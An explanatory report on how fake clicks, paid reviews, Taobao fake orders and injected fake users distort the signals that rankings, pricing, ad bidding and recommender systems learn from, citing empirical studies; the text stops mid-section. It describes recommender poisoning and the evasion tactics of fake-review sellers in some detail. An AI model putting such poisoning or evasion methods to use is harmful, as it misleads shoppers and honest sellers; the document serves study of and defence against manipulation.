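# How Fake and Automated Activity Corrupts the Market Signals That AI Systems Learn From

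## How market signals train algorithms, and how false activity enters them

Online shops, search engines, ride-hailing services and advertising exchanges rely on software that adjusts itself to records of what people do. The software moves a product up the page when shoppers click it, raises a fare when many riders want a car at once, and bids more for advertising space whose visitors tend to buy. A *market signal* is a recorded action, such as a sale, click, rating, ride request or vote, that a system treats as evidence of what people want or will pay. This evidence is usually good, since most clicks come from people who were at least curious. But the system receives only the record, and a script or a paid accomplice can produce the same record without any interest in the product. *Synthetic activity* means recorded actions that do not express the preference or demand they appear to show,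 whether bots, paid people or AI agents produce them. The *contamination rate* is the share of recorded signals that is synthetic.

### What each system learns from

A shop's search ranking predicts what a customer will buy, based largely on what past customers did. Amazon publicly lists some of its ranking factors, including how often other customers bought an item, its price, its delivery speed and how often buyers return it. Its help page *Searching and Browsing for Items* adds the customer's own earlier purchases and clicks. Amazon tells sellers that its separate Best Sellers Rank is based on sales volume, gives recent sales more weight, and ignores page views and reviews. Google's web search relies on clicks. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a report of testimony by a Google executive, describes a component called Navboost that stores the clicks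 on queries from the past 13 months. The choice of signal matters to forgers because a false sale costs at least a marketplace fee and perhaps the goods, while a false click costs almost nothing.

Many shops and video services run a *recommender system*, software that chooses and orders items for a user by learning from past behaviour. Other users supply its data, actively through ratings and comments or passively through clicks, views and purchases. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider can therefore register false users and add their ratings to the training data, which researchers call poisoning.

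*Dynamic pricing* means setting prices automatically from current estimates of supply and demand. A ride-hailing service estimates demand from the ride requests in an area and supply from the free drivers there. An online shop can estimate demand by testing different prices. If 30 of 100 visitors buy at $10 and 27 of 100 buy at $12, the higher price earns $3.24 per visitor instead of $3.00, so the software keeps it.

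An advertiser who buys space through an automated auction usually wants a *conversion*, the action the advertiser pays to obtain, such as a purchase, an app installation or a completed form. The bidding software multiplies the value of a conversion by the estimated chance that a click leads to one. If a conversion is worth $50 and the chance is 2%, a click is worth $1. If false form-fillers push the estimate to 4%, the software offers $2 for the same click. The estimate comes from earlier clicks and conversions. In slides for the Google search monopoly case, the US Department of Justice listed Google's PCTR and PCVR auction models, which predict click and conversion rates, among the models Google trains on user data. The advertising industry calls ad views and clicks that do not come from a genuinely interested person *invalid traffic*.

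Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then adjust its answers by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training shifts it towards those that received a higher score, or *reward signal*. Some developers base this score partly on what users do, such as giving an answer a thumbs-up, voting for one of two answers shown side by side, or keeping a suggested line of code.

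All these systems also shape the records they learn from. A shopper cannot click a product that the page never showed, and a rider who sees a doubled fare may not request the ride. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output determines what people see and the system then learns from how they respond.

### Eleven false clicks

Suppose a shop has shown two products 1,000 times each, in equally good places, and ranks them by click rate. Product A has 50 clicks, a rate of 5%, and product B has 40, or 4%, so A comes first. Then someone sends eleven false visitors to B, and all of them click. B now has 51 clicks in 1,011 views, or 5.04%, and moves above A. Ten false clicks would have left it at 4.95%. The contamination rate is about 1% of B's views but more than a fifth of its clicks. The number of false clicks needed grows with the number of views. If each product had 100,000 views and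 the same original click rates, B would need 1,053 false clicks to pass A.

Real shoppers now see B first. Suppose they all look at the first product, only half go on to the second, and those who look at a product click it at the same rate as before. Over the next 1,000 page views, B gets 40 real clicks and A gets 25, even though A is still the better product.

| Stage | A: clicks in views | B: clicks in views | First place |
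|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false clicks | 50 in 1,000 (5.00%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.00%) | A |
| After eleven false clicks | 50 in 1,000 (5.00%) | 51 in 1,011 (5.04%) | B |
| After 1,000 more real page views | 75 in 2,000 (3.75%) | 91 in 2,011 (4.53%) | B |
| After the shop deletes the false clicks | 75 in 2,000 (3.75%) | 80 in 2,000 (4.00%) | B |

By the last row, the shop has removed every false click, but B still ranks first on clicks from real people. Deleting the false clicks would have restored A to first place only if the shop had done it within the first 666 page views.

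How closely real shops match this example depends on how sharply visitors' attention drops down the page and whether the shop corrects for that drop. If a shop knew that only half its visitors looked at the second position, it could count 500 new views for A instead of 1,000. A's rate would then stay at 5%, and A would return to the top within about fifty page views, even with the false clicks still in the data.

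Ordinary records make it hard to tell how steeply clicks fall with position, because good products tend to rank high anyway. But the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order in about 30% of the searches in a data set from 2012 and 2013. Using these searches, Greminger (2022) estimated in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* that each place further down the list lowered a hotel's click rate by about 0.19 percentage points, compared with an average rate of roughly 4%. That decline is much gentler than the one in the example. At that rate, a product with A's one-point advantage that sat just below B would regain its place once the shop deleted the false clicks. Position alone would hide the advantage only if the product sat at least six places below B.

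On some pages, attention falls off far more steeply than on Expedia's. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) analyses the extreme case, in which real customers look only at the top product and leave, so the shop gets no new evidence about the lower one. False users who arrive early can click B, pass over A, and lock in the wrong order permanently. In the numbers above, 251 false views of A without a click would bring its record just under 4%, below B's true rate, and later customers would not correct it because they would see only B. The standard measure of this loss is *regret*, the revenue or clicks a learning algorithm forgoes compared with always making the best fixed choice. Here it is one click per hundred customers for as long as the shop keeps the order. Mathematical guarantees for more robust algorithms limit the regret for a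 given *corruption budget*, C, the largest number of false signals that the analysis allows an adversary to insert.

A higher position also helps some products more than others. Greminger estimates that it brought more than three times as many extra clicks to a hotel with very attractive features as to one with poor ones. So a bad product that rises on false clicks gains less from the rise than a good one would. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) found that, in the Expedia experiment, the order changed which hotels people looked at but not whether they booked a hotel once they had looked. A shop that learns from purchases per visit to a product's page therefore absorbs less of the false advantage than one that learns from clicks.

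### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is a biased estimate. The shop estimates B's click rate at 5.04% when the true rate is 4%, and deleting the false records corrects the error.

False activity also changes what real people see and do. Deleting the false activity may then repair nothing, because the later clicks are genuine. This can happen even without a ranking algorithm, if the page displays a popularity count. Hanson and Putler (1996), in *Hits and Misses*, matched similar programs on a large commercial online service and inflated the download count of one in each pair by downloading it repeatedly. Subscribers then downloaded the inflated programs substantially more. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity order of songs by unknown bands in an experimental music market with 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity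 became real.

However, it did not become real for the market as a whole. People who sample a good song are more likely to download it, so good songs gradually rise again even when downloads determine the ranking. This can take a long time, as MIT News reported of a later model of these markets. Recovery was much faster in a real video-on-demand service. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2016) artificially promoted and demoted films in the lists of peer ratings, and later ratings returned the films to their proper positions relatively quickly. They tentatively attribute this to customers already knowing a good deal about the films.

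How few reviews a product has seems to matter as much as how little buyers know about it. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a market of 50 items with one malicious reviewer, who gave the worst item the top rating and the best item the lowest. Those two ratings did the most damage when the items had no earlier reviews, and they barely affected overall accuracy when each item already had five to ten. This is only a simulation with a single attacker, but together with the experiments it suggests that false popularity is most likely to last when a product is new and buyers know little about it.

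False activity also weakens fraud detectors, which are often learning systems themselves and need examples of genuine behaviour for comparison. Suppose that 1 in 100 genuine accounts, but 90 in 100 false ones, place an order within ten seconds of arriving. Ordering that quickly should be a strong warning sign. But if a tenth of the accounts in the platform's file of genuine customers are undetected fakes, about 10% of the file will show this behaviour instead of 1%, and the detector will have much less reason to flag it. Contamination rates that count only detected fakes are also probably too low, because they leave out the activity that imitates customers best. Golrezaei and colleagues analyse a platform that cannot tell real customers from false ones and must still learn the right product ranking.

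### Who produces the false signals

Much synthetic activity is fraud committed for direct payment, and it corrupts the data as a side effect. For example, a website owner who is paid for each ad click can use bots to click the ads. Those clicks also enter the data that bidding software uses to estimate what such clicks are worth.

In other cases, manipulators target the algorithm itself. Golrezaei and colleagues describe click farms, which use fake users to click on chosen products. They also cite a press report that some Amazon sellers pay "black hat" companies $10,000 a month for a place near the top of the ranking. Such manipulators have reason to study how the ranking algorithm learns, place fake clicks early, and use no more of them than they need.

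Automation can do similar damage even when nobody intends to deceive. A price-comparison program visits a shop, reads a price and leaves. If ten such programs visit the shop that tried $10 and $12 while the price is $12, the shop records 27 buyers among 110 visitors. Earnings fall to $2.95 per visitor, and the software goes back to $10, even though no customer has changed their mind. Similarly, an AI agent that opens forty product pages to buy one kettle leaves thirty-nine visits that look like a person's interest.

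These motives require different defences. Bots that click for money are no longer worth running once the payments stop. A seller who manipulates a ranking may accept a loss on every false order and treat it as a marketing expense. The operator of an honest program has no reason to hide its visits, and could label them if the platform provided a way to do so and did not penalise labelled visits.

### Goodhart's law and fabricated signals

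In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and is usually shortened to say that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Rankings and rewards encourage this even when every user is real. A seller whose ranking depends on clicks will choose a flattering photograph, and a website that depends on them will run teasing headlines. The clicks are real and come from people who are at least briefly interested, but they become a weaker sign of a satisfied customer.

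A fabricated signal breaks an earlier link, between the recorded activity and anyone's real interest. The flattering photograph has to attract real people, so their attention limits its effect, whereas a script can add clicks until the cost or the risk of discovery gets too high. A shop can address the photograph problem by choosing a better measure, such as purchases that customers do not return. Against fabrication, a better measure helps only to the extent that it is more expensive to fake, since whoever bought the clicks may be willing to buy the purchases too. The shop then has to establish who acted and why. The distinction between the two problems is not always clear. A paid reviewer can be a real person who receives a real parcel, but the order is still synthetic because it reflects the seller's budget rather than what the buyer wanted.

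## Paid reviews on Amazon and in Apple's App Store

Amazon sellers organise a large trade in paid reviews through private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into these groups and then tracked the advertised products on Amazon. From late March to October 2020, they found about 23 active groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each. Sellers posted 568 requests per group per day, or roughly 13,000 a day across all groups, though some products appeared repeatedly. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

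### How the refund trade works

A seller posts a photograph of the product and promises a refund. An interested member agrees the terms by private message, buys the product on Amazon and leaves a five-star review. The seller then repays the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had reviewed other products, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photographs. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase".

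To avoid detection, sellers send reviewers search words instead of a link to the product. The reviewer types these into Amazon's search box and looks through the results for the right title or picture. Amazon's records then show someone who searched for, say, a humidifier, passed over the others and bought this one. The seller pays for a star rating and also gets a search, a click and a purchase, all from an ordinary customer's account with a history that a fake order without a real buyer would lack.

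Most of the cost of a paid review is the product itself. Suppose a lamp sells for $25, costs $15 to make, and Amazon keeps 8% of the price. The seller loses the $15 lamp, $2 to Amazon, $1.64 in sales tax and about 73 cents to PayPal, so the review costs about $19.40. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself once it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the lamp costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, sellers therefore gain more from buying reviews when their products are cheap to make. Sherry He and colleagues expected these to be the lower-quality products.

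### Ratings, sales and search position

The research assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups roughly at random, found them on Amazon with the sellers' own search words, and noted the dates of each product's first and last recruiting posts. He and colleagues compared these products with 2,714 competitors that often appeared on the same search pages. Few of the 1,500 were new or badly rated. The median product already had 45 reviews, the average rating was 4.4 stars, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon when recruiting began. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

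After the first Facebook post, the average rating in a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to fall after two weeks. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from around 16 units to around 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results. Their position number fell by about a third relative to the competitors, which would move a product from 90th place to about 60th.

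These results compare products before and after the campaigns began, so they cannot show what would have happened without the fake reviews. Sellers chose when to start, usually after several weeks of falling sales, and tended to cut prices and buy more advertising at the same time. The sales figure also includes the paid reviewers' own purchases. Products received about six reviews a week before their campaigns and nearly twice as many during them, so there were about as many extra reviews as the four extra sales. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different subsets of the products, but it is reason enough not to treat the four extra buyers as real customers.

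There is also a causal estimate of the effect of paid reviews on sales. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and did so without its usual delay. Sellers who started buying reviews around then soon lost the reviews they had paid for. He and colleagues used 78 such products as a control group for 1,412 others, then narrowed the groups to 48 and 987 so that they matched in age, ratings and number of reviews. Amazon appeared to have targeted reviewers rather than products, so which products lost their reviews was largely a matter of chance. Changes in prices, coupons and advertising did not differ between the two groups.

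The other products' sales rank improved by 31% relative to the control group. Much of this difference arose because the control products' rank worsened by about 22%, while that of the others improved by about 16%. The comparison also reduces the problem of the paid purchases. To the extent that reviewers had already bought the control products before Amazon deleted their reviews, those purchases count in both groups, and the difference comes from the reviews.

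The control group is small, however, and the deletions coincided with the first pandemic closures in the United States, when demand for household goods was changing quickly. The estimate accounts for changes that affected all products in the same week, but not for those that affected some products more than others. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with made-up deletion dates, they found no difference between the groups, which makes the result more credible.

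He and colleagues have no such estimate for search position, only a descriptive pattern. Two months after the last Facebook post, the products had kept most of their gain in search position, but their ratings and sales had fallen. Since the products were still easy to find, they conclude that sales fell because shoppers saw worse ratings. They also see no sign that Amazon demoted products in search when it deleted their reviews.

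The gain may last partly because deleting a review does not delete the search, click and purchase that came with it. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) found that, among past outcomes, sales and the number of good reviews in the previous two weeks best predicted a product's place in Amazon's results. A paid reviewer adds to both, but that alone would not explain an advantage that outlasts the campaign by two months. Either Amazon's ranking also uses much older records, or the better position attracts enough real customers to sustain itself, a feedback loop like the one in the eleven-click example.

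### Whether good products buy the fakes

Fake reviews might do little harm if the sellers of the best products bought most of them. Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in a 2006 model how this could happen. For example, if a rise from 3.5 to 4 stars brings a product 10 extra sales a week, but a rise from 4 to 4.5 stars brings 30, the seller of the better product has more reason to pay for the extra half star. If sellers of better products buy more fake reviews, the gap between the products' ratings widens, and a shopper who allows for inflated ratings can tell the products apart more easily. Gandhi and colleagues consider it plausible that higher-rated products gain more sales from the same rise in rating on Amazon, where ratings affect search results.

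Economists have made a similar argument about advertising. The seller of a good product gains more from a first customer, who may come back or recommend it, and so can afford to spend more on attracting one. A good new product with no reviews might need a few paid ones to get started, and would then earn unpaid ones.

On Amazon, ratings fell after sellers stopped buying reviews and ended up lower than when the campaign began, although both arguments predict that they stay high. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products listed for less than 60 days did worst, and more than a fifth of their ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. Words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money" were typical of one-star reviews written after a campaign, while earlier ones dealt more with details specific to one product, such as a duvet or milk frother.

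A one-star review can also come from a buyer who was led to expect too much. A decent lamp rated 4.8 stars may annoy its buyers more than the same lamp rated 4.2. Sherry He and colleagues accept that ratings measure quality imperfectly, but they count buyers as harmed whether the product is bad or just overrated, since a misled buyer has either paid too much or passed over something better. The difference matters more for Dellarocas's argument, because an overrated product could still be better than its rivals.

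Gandhi and colleagues tried to measure quality more directly by excluding fake reviews. They used a method from *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, a 2022 paper by He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two others, to identify products that share unusually many reviewers. They then treated anyone who had given five stars to several such products as a fake reviewer. By this measure, fake reviewers wrote an average of 47% of the five-star reviews of products known to have bought fakes, and under 1% of those of honest products. With those reviewers removed, the chance that a buyer left a top rating averaged 41% for the manipulators' products and 64% for the others. Buyers' disappointment may still lower the 41% figure somewhat, but the gap is wide and is the opposite of what Dellarocas's argument requires.

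The argument may hold better where the reward does not depend on praise, because a seller with poor goods gains little from paying for honest reviews. Gandhi and colleagues cite research by Li, Tadelis and Zhou on incentivised reviews at the Chinese marketplace Taobao, where high-quality sellers were the ones who chose to offer them. Amazon also permits some incentivised reviews, but the reviewer must disclose the reward and receives the same amount for criticism as for praise.

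### What honest sellers, shoppers and Amazon lose

To estimate the effect on the whole market, Gandhi and colleagues simulated Amazon with and without fake reviews. They first asked shoppers to look at product pages and guess how likely each product was to have bought fakes, and paid them more for better guesses. Shoppers estimated how common fake reviews were reasonably well, but were bad at identifying which products had them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor clue, and gave little weight to whether a product had many reviews, which is one of the best signs of an honest rating. Letting them read the reviews did not improve their guesses.

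The model combines these beliefs with data on prices, sales and search positions to estimate how demand responds to a rating. Sellers in the simulation then adjust their prices, and each week's sales affect the next week's search positions and the arrival of new reviews, which in turn affect later sales.

In the 2025 version, manipulators charged higher prices and sold on average 27.2% more units than they would have without fake reviews, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. Honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer and lowered their prices to compete. These percentages come from the simulation and apply only to the manipulators and their close competitors. Because the honest products had far larger total sales, their 4.4% drop can equal or exceed the manipulators' gain in units. In the 2024 version's simulation, the manipulators gained about 168,000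 units and the honest sellers lost about 185,000.

Honest sellers' lower prices helped some shoppers, but the losses from bad purchases outweighed this benefit. Gandhi and colleagues also separated the effect of false ratings from the effect of distrust, which is shoppers' suspicion that any rating might be fake. The table shows their simulated results from the 2024 version as changes from a market with no fake reviews and full trust. Shoppers' benefit is the value they get from their purchases minus the price they pay.

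| Fake reviews | Shoppers' attitude | Manipulators' unit sales | Honest sellers' unit sales | Shoppers' benefit | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Trusting | +27.6% | −2.6% | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| Absent | Distrustful | −3.0% | −1.5% | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Present | Distrustful | +25.4% | −4.1% | −0.7% | −1.0% |

When shoppers distrust reviews, honest sellers lose money even if there are no fakes, because a good rating does less to set them apart. Shoppers benefit slightly in that case, because sellers who cannot compete on ratings turn to price instead.

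The last column shows why Amazon has a mixed incentive to police reviews. The last row is closest to the actual market. If Amazon quietly deleted every fake review and shoppers remained as suspicious as before, its revenue would fall by a further 0.8% or so, because the manipulators would lose sales. If shoppers noticed and regained their trust, revenue would rise by about 1%. It would rise even more if shoppers trusted the ratings while the fakes stayed up, though Gandhi and colleagues doubt that shoppers would be fooled for long.

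The text of the 2024 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* stated that fake reviews slightly raised Amazon's revenue overall, but this does not fit the simulated totals in the same draft. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Either way, the amount Amazon gains or loses is small compared with the manipulators' gains, and Amazon earns more from a visible crackdown than from an unnoticed one.

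### Fake one-star reviews in the App Store

Sellers on Amazon have little reason to buy bad reviews for a rival. Gandhi and colleagues put the median net cost of a fake review at $11.70 for the seller's own product and $26.48 for a close competitor's, because the competitor keeps the proceeds of the sale. Customers who turn away from the competitor may also buy from a third seller. Attacks on free apps should be cheaper because the attacker doesn't have to pay for the app.

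Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied the effects of such attacks. They collected 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps, covering every app that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple later removed about 10% of the reviews. With the help of a large language model, Gu and colleagues classed 86% of the removed reviews as manipulated and the rest as other violations. Detected manipulation therefore made up nearly 9% of all the reviews collected.

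Doubling an app's fake five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% better ranking (82 places) within a week. Doubling its fake one-star reviews was associated with a 9.2% better ranking (68 places). These figures don't show the effect of a campaign of any particular size, because doubling can mean adding two reviews or two thousand, depending on how many the app already had.

Gu and colleagues suggest that shoppers recognise many of the fake one-star reviews and disregard them. When they compared the texts, fake praise closely resembled genuine praise, while fake criticism differed more from genuine criticism. The app also gains visibility from having more reviews, which may outweigh any harm from the criticism.

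Because the study uses an app's ranking as its measure of sales, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from Apple's ranking algorithm and how much from shoppers. If the algorithm counts reviews, a fake review could raise an app's ranking before any real person responds to it. If the accounts that left the reviews first downloaded the app, those downloads alone could have raised its ranking. Real users may also have downloaded an app because it looked popular.

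Differences between apps give some support to the last explanation. The effects were weaker for paid apps, non-game apps and apps from large, established developers. Gu and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny by users who have more to lose from a bad choice. There is no obvious reason why an algorithm that simply counted reviews would give a fake review of a banking app less weight than one of a puzzle game. But these apps also differ in other ways, such as how much they advertise, so the pattern is not conclusive.

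The one-star result could also arise without the reviews helping the app. Competitors have the most reason to attack an app that is already rising, so fake one-star reviews would coincide with a better ranking even if they had no effect on it or slowed the rise a little. The five-star result has a similar weakness, since a developer who buys reviews may also buy advertising in the same week, as many Amazon sellers did.

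The gain lasted about a month, after which the association turned negative as Apple found and removed the fake reviews. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* reports that the full correction took up to six months. Amazon was also slow. In the study by He and colleagues, half of the reviews it deleted had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the campaigns were over within six days, so most deletions came after the seller had already made the extra sales. The deletions were reasonably well aimed, however. Amazon removed about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fakes, compared with 23% on products with no observed purchases of fake reviews.

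### Reviews and summaries written by AI

Sellers can now use a chatbot to write reviews. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, July 2025) covers 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products. A detector made by Spero's company, Pangram, marked 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-written. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human reviews, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22%.

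The share of fake reviews could be higher or lower than 3%. Some satisfied customers use a chatbot because they dislike writing, and their reviews express a real opinion. The count would also miss reviews that paid people wrote themselves, like most of those in the Facebook trade of 2020. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI detection, and a detector that wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred would produce about 290 of the 909 cases. The surplus of five-star ratings is harder to dismiss, but people who let a chatbot write for them may be less inclined to complain.

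Spero also found that 93% of the AI-written reviews carried the Verified Purchase badge, and concluded that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. The badge was already a weak sign in 2020. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted had the badge, as did 96% of those it kept.

Chatbots probably don't change the refund trade much, because they save only the reviewer's time. In the lamp example, the review cost the seller about $19.40, almost all of it for the lamp, fees and tax. Chatbots could make more difference where people recognize fake reviews by their wording. If App Store users ignore fake one-star reviews because they read differently from real ones, better-written fakes might start to do the damage their buyers intended, though so far this is only a risk.

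Amazon introduced AI summaries of customer reviews in 2023. In Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023), Hollenbeck warned that the summaries were "immediately going to be a target for sellers to manipulate" unless the algorithm could weed out fake reviews. Ghosh, another researcher in the report, was more hopeful, saying that shoppers usually read only the top few reviews and give too much weight to the latest one, and that a summary of all the reviews might correct this.

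Suppose a product has 100 reviews, of which 80 give five stars, and 38 of those 80 are fake, close to the 47% average that Gandhi and colleagues estimated. If the seller asked the 38 fake reviewers to praise the battery, a summary of the most frequent remarks will probably begin with the battery. But a shopper who reads three reviews might see one from a buyer whose battery died.

Fake reviews may also make up a larger share of the text than of the reviews. In the data from He and colleagues, the reviews that Amazon later deleted were about a fifth longer than those it kept. A summary that draws more on long and detailed reviews would give fakes extra weight. If Amazon takes weeks to find the fakes, their claims can stay in the summary until Amazon deletes the reviews and rewrites it.

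The summarising software may add a bias of its own. In their March 2026 slides, *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen describe a "positivity bias" in AI-generated review summaries. Such a bias would favour an overpraised product even if the software treated every review equally. It differs from over-representing fake reviews because it can arise even when every review is genuine. To measure over-representation, researchers would need to know which reviews are fake and compare summaries written with and without them.

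### Law and enforcement

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a rule that bars the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews. The maximum penalty is almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The commission had brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site in 2019. In the United Kingdom, a ban on fake reviews under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025.

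A fine of that size is enormous compared with the $11.70 that a fake review typically costs, so even a small chance of paying it should deter a seller within reach of the US courts. But many sellers are beyond their reach. When He and colleagues searched US trademark records for the products' sellers, they found a match for about 70% of the products. Of those, 84% had a seller in China, mostly in Shenzhen or Guangzhou.

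Amazon has concentrated on the brokers who sell or solicit fake reviews. It reports taking legal action against 115 of them over two years, and says that more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped dealing in fake reviews in 2024 as a result. That year, a Milan court ruled for Amazon, closed the site Realreviews.it and banned its operator from similar business. In 2025 Amazon and the travel site Tripadvisor sued the operators of another Italian site, which had allegedly offered refunds for five-star reviews on both platforms.

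Amazon also says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024 before they appeared. This figure doesn't show how many fake reviews got through.

Banning the products outright might not help shoppers. When Gandhi and colleagues removed every manipulator from their simulated market, shoppers were worse off because the remaining sellers faced less competition and raised their prices by 1.5%. The researchers suggest a narrower penalty: Amazon would lower a product's search position when it deletes the fake reviews. The seller would then lose the one advantage that outlasted the campaign, which they think could make buying fake reviews highly unprofitable instead of profitable. The penalty would work best if Amazon detected the reviews quickly, since a seller whose campaign lasts six days can collect several weeks of extra sales before a penalty on day 53.

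## Fake orders on Taobao and fake users in recommender systems

Sellers on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao have paid people to place fake orders, a practice known as brushing. The seller sends an empty parcel or nothing at all, and the buyer still confirms delivery and leaves a top rating. This avoids the main cost of a paid Amazon review, which is the product itself. Sellers do it because each completed sale with a good rating earned them one reputation point, and search results usually put sellers with a high reputation first.

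### The trade in fake orders

Sellers find these buyers through websites that work like job boards. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, monitored five of the sites for two months in early 2014. They counted 219,165 jobs from 11,130 sellers, or about 20 per seller. Buyers took a new job within five minutes on average. The goods in these orders had a total price of at least $3.45 million, while the sites earned only about $46,000.

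To post a job, the seller deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the site. The buyer orders the product on Taobao and pays through Alipay, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. For physical goods, the seller enters a courier's tracking number, which the site sells for 40 to 70 cents, though there is usually no parcel. A few days later the buyer confirms delivery, Alipay pays the seller, and the site refunds the buyer and pays them the commission, keeping 20% of it.

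The seller gets the price of the goods back, so a fake order costs only the commission, which averaged 28 to 38 cents depending on the site, and the tracking number. The total is about a dollar at most, less than a tenth of the $11.70 that a fake review typically costs on Amazon.

On every site, at least 73% of the jobs required the buyer to imitate an ordinary shopper in some way. Most often, the buyer had to search for the product by keyword and look at three other shops before entering the seller's. As in Amazon's refund trade, a job therefore leaves a search and several page views in the records as well as an order and a rating.

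To identify the shops buying fake orders, the researchers accepted jobs and cancelled them once they had seen the shop's name. They found 4,109 shops this way and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen Taobao sellers. The shops that bought fake orders gained reputation at least ten times as fast. One site had also begun selling a service for less than $100 that raised a shop's reputation in a day by as much as an honest seller would gain in a year or more.

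Much of the tenfold difference arises because every fake order directly adds a point. The comparison does not show how many real customers the extra points attracted. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since half of the identified shops were no more than 18 months old, and new shops have more reason to chase growth than established ones.

### How many sellers Taobao caught

Taobao penalised 89 of the 4,109 sellers (2.2%) by resetting their reputation to zero or closing their shops. It may have caught more after the study ended. But the researchers could not open jobs that required an older or better-documented buyer account than theirs. The sellers who posted those jobs were probably more careful than average, so the share caught among all 11,130 sellers could have been even lower.

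Taobao kept the details of its detection system secret. Sellers and job sites inferred from past penalties that it probably checked buyers' accounts, locations and browsing, as well as payments and parcel tracking, and they adapted to each check. Xu and colleagues advise platforms to combine browsing behaviour with other evidence because paid buyers can learn to browse convincingly.

Another approach is to examine the shop instead of its customers. *Statistical Detection of Collective Data Fraud* (2020) argues that even if each fake buyer looks genuine, the fake orders still distort the shop's overall pattern of transactions. For example, a shop that normally sells a few of each of its forty products might suddenly start selling thirty of one lamp every day. But a discount or a popular video could cause the same jump, and new shops, which were among the main buyers of fake orders, have no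 normal pattern to compare with.

### Invented co-views

The visits to three other shops can also affect the "people who viewed this also viewed" recommendations that many shops and video sites show. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, explain that these systems are built on the assumption that items often visited together in the past will go together in future. The systems count how often each item is viewed and how often each pair is viewed together (co-views). Yang, Gong and Cai show that an attacker can make such a system recommend a chosen item by adding a limited number of fake co-views.

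Suppose a shop sells three kettles. At the top of each kettle's page, it recommends whichever product the most viewers of that kettle also viewed. The shop also has a new toaster, which no one who viewed a kettle has viewed.

| Page | Viewers | Viewers who also viewed the top recommendation | False co-views the toaster needs to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling kettle | 50,000 | 4,000 | 4,001 |
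| Ordinary kettle | 1,000 | 80 | 81 |
| Rarely viewed kettle | 50 | 4 | 5 |

On all three pages, 8% of viewers also viewed the top recommendation, but five false visits are enough to replace it on the third. Fewer people then see the toaster there. If each page later attracts as many new viewers as it has already had, the toaster reaches about 12 real people per false visit on the first two pages and 10 on the third. Recommendations on rarely viewed pages are therefore the easiest to change, although each false visit reaches no more people than it would on a busier page. These pages matter most to a small seller, who can arrange five false visits but not 4,001.

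The number of false co-views needed also depends on how many people view the promoted product. A shop may correct for popularity so that its bestsellers do not appear on every page. Suppose it divides a product's co-views by that product's total viewers, and the top recommendation scores 4%. A toaster with 10,000 viewers and no co-views would need 417 false ones to overtake it, while a toaster with ten viewers would need only one. The shop could ignore pairs with fewer than, say, 100 co-views, but then new products would take longer to appear.

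On Taobao, buyers chose the three other shops at random, so any false co-views were probably spread too thinly to affect busy pages, though a handful could have been enough to affect a rarely viewed one. *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that most detection methods assume the defender already knows certain properties of the attack, which is partly why deliberate campaigns are hard to detect.

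### Steady accuracy scores, changed recommendations

Researchers cannot easily add fake users to a working platform, so they add them to public datasets and retrain a recommender on the result. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, did this with systems that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Two datasets contained film ratings from MovieLens, and two contained visits to places in New York and Tokyo from Foursquare, with between 943 and 6,040 real users in each. Betello added between 1% and 20% as many fake users as real ones. The fake users chose random items, popular items, unpopular items or films from one genre.

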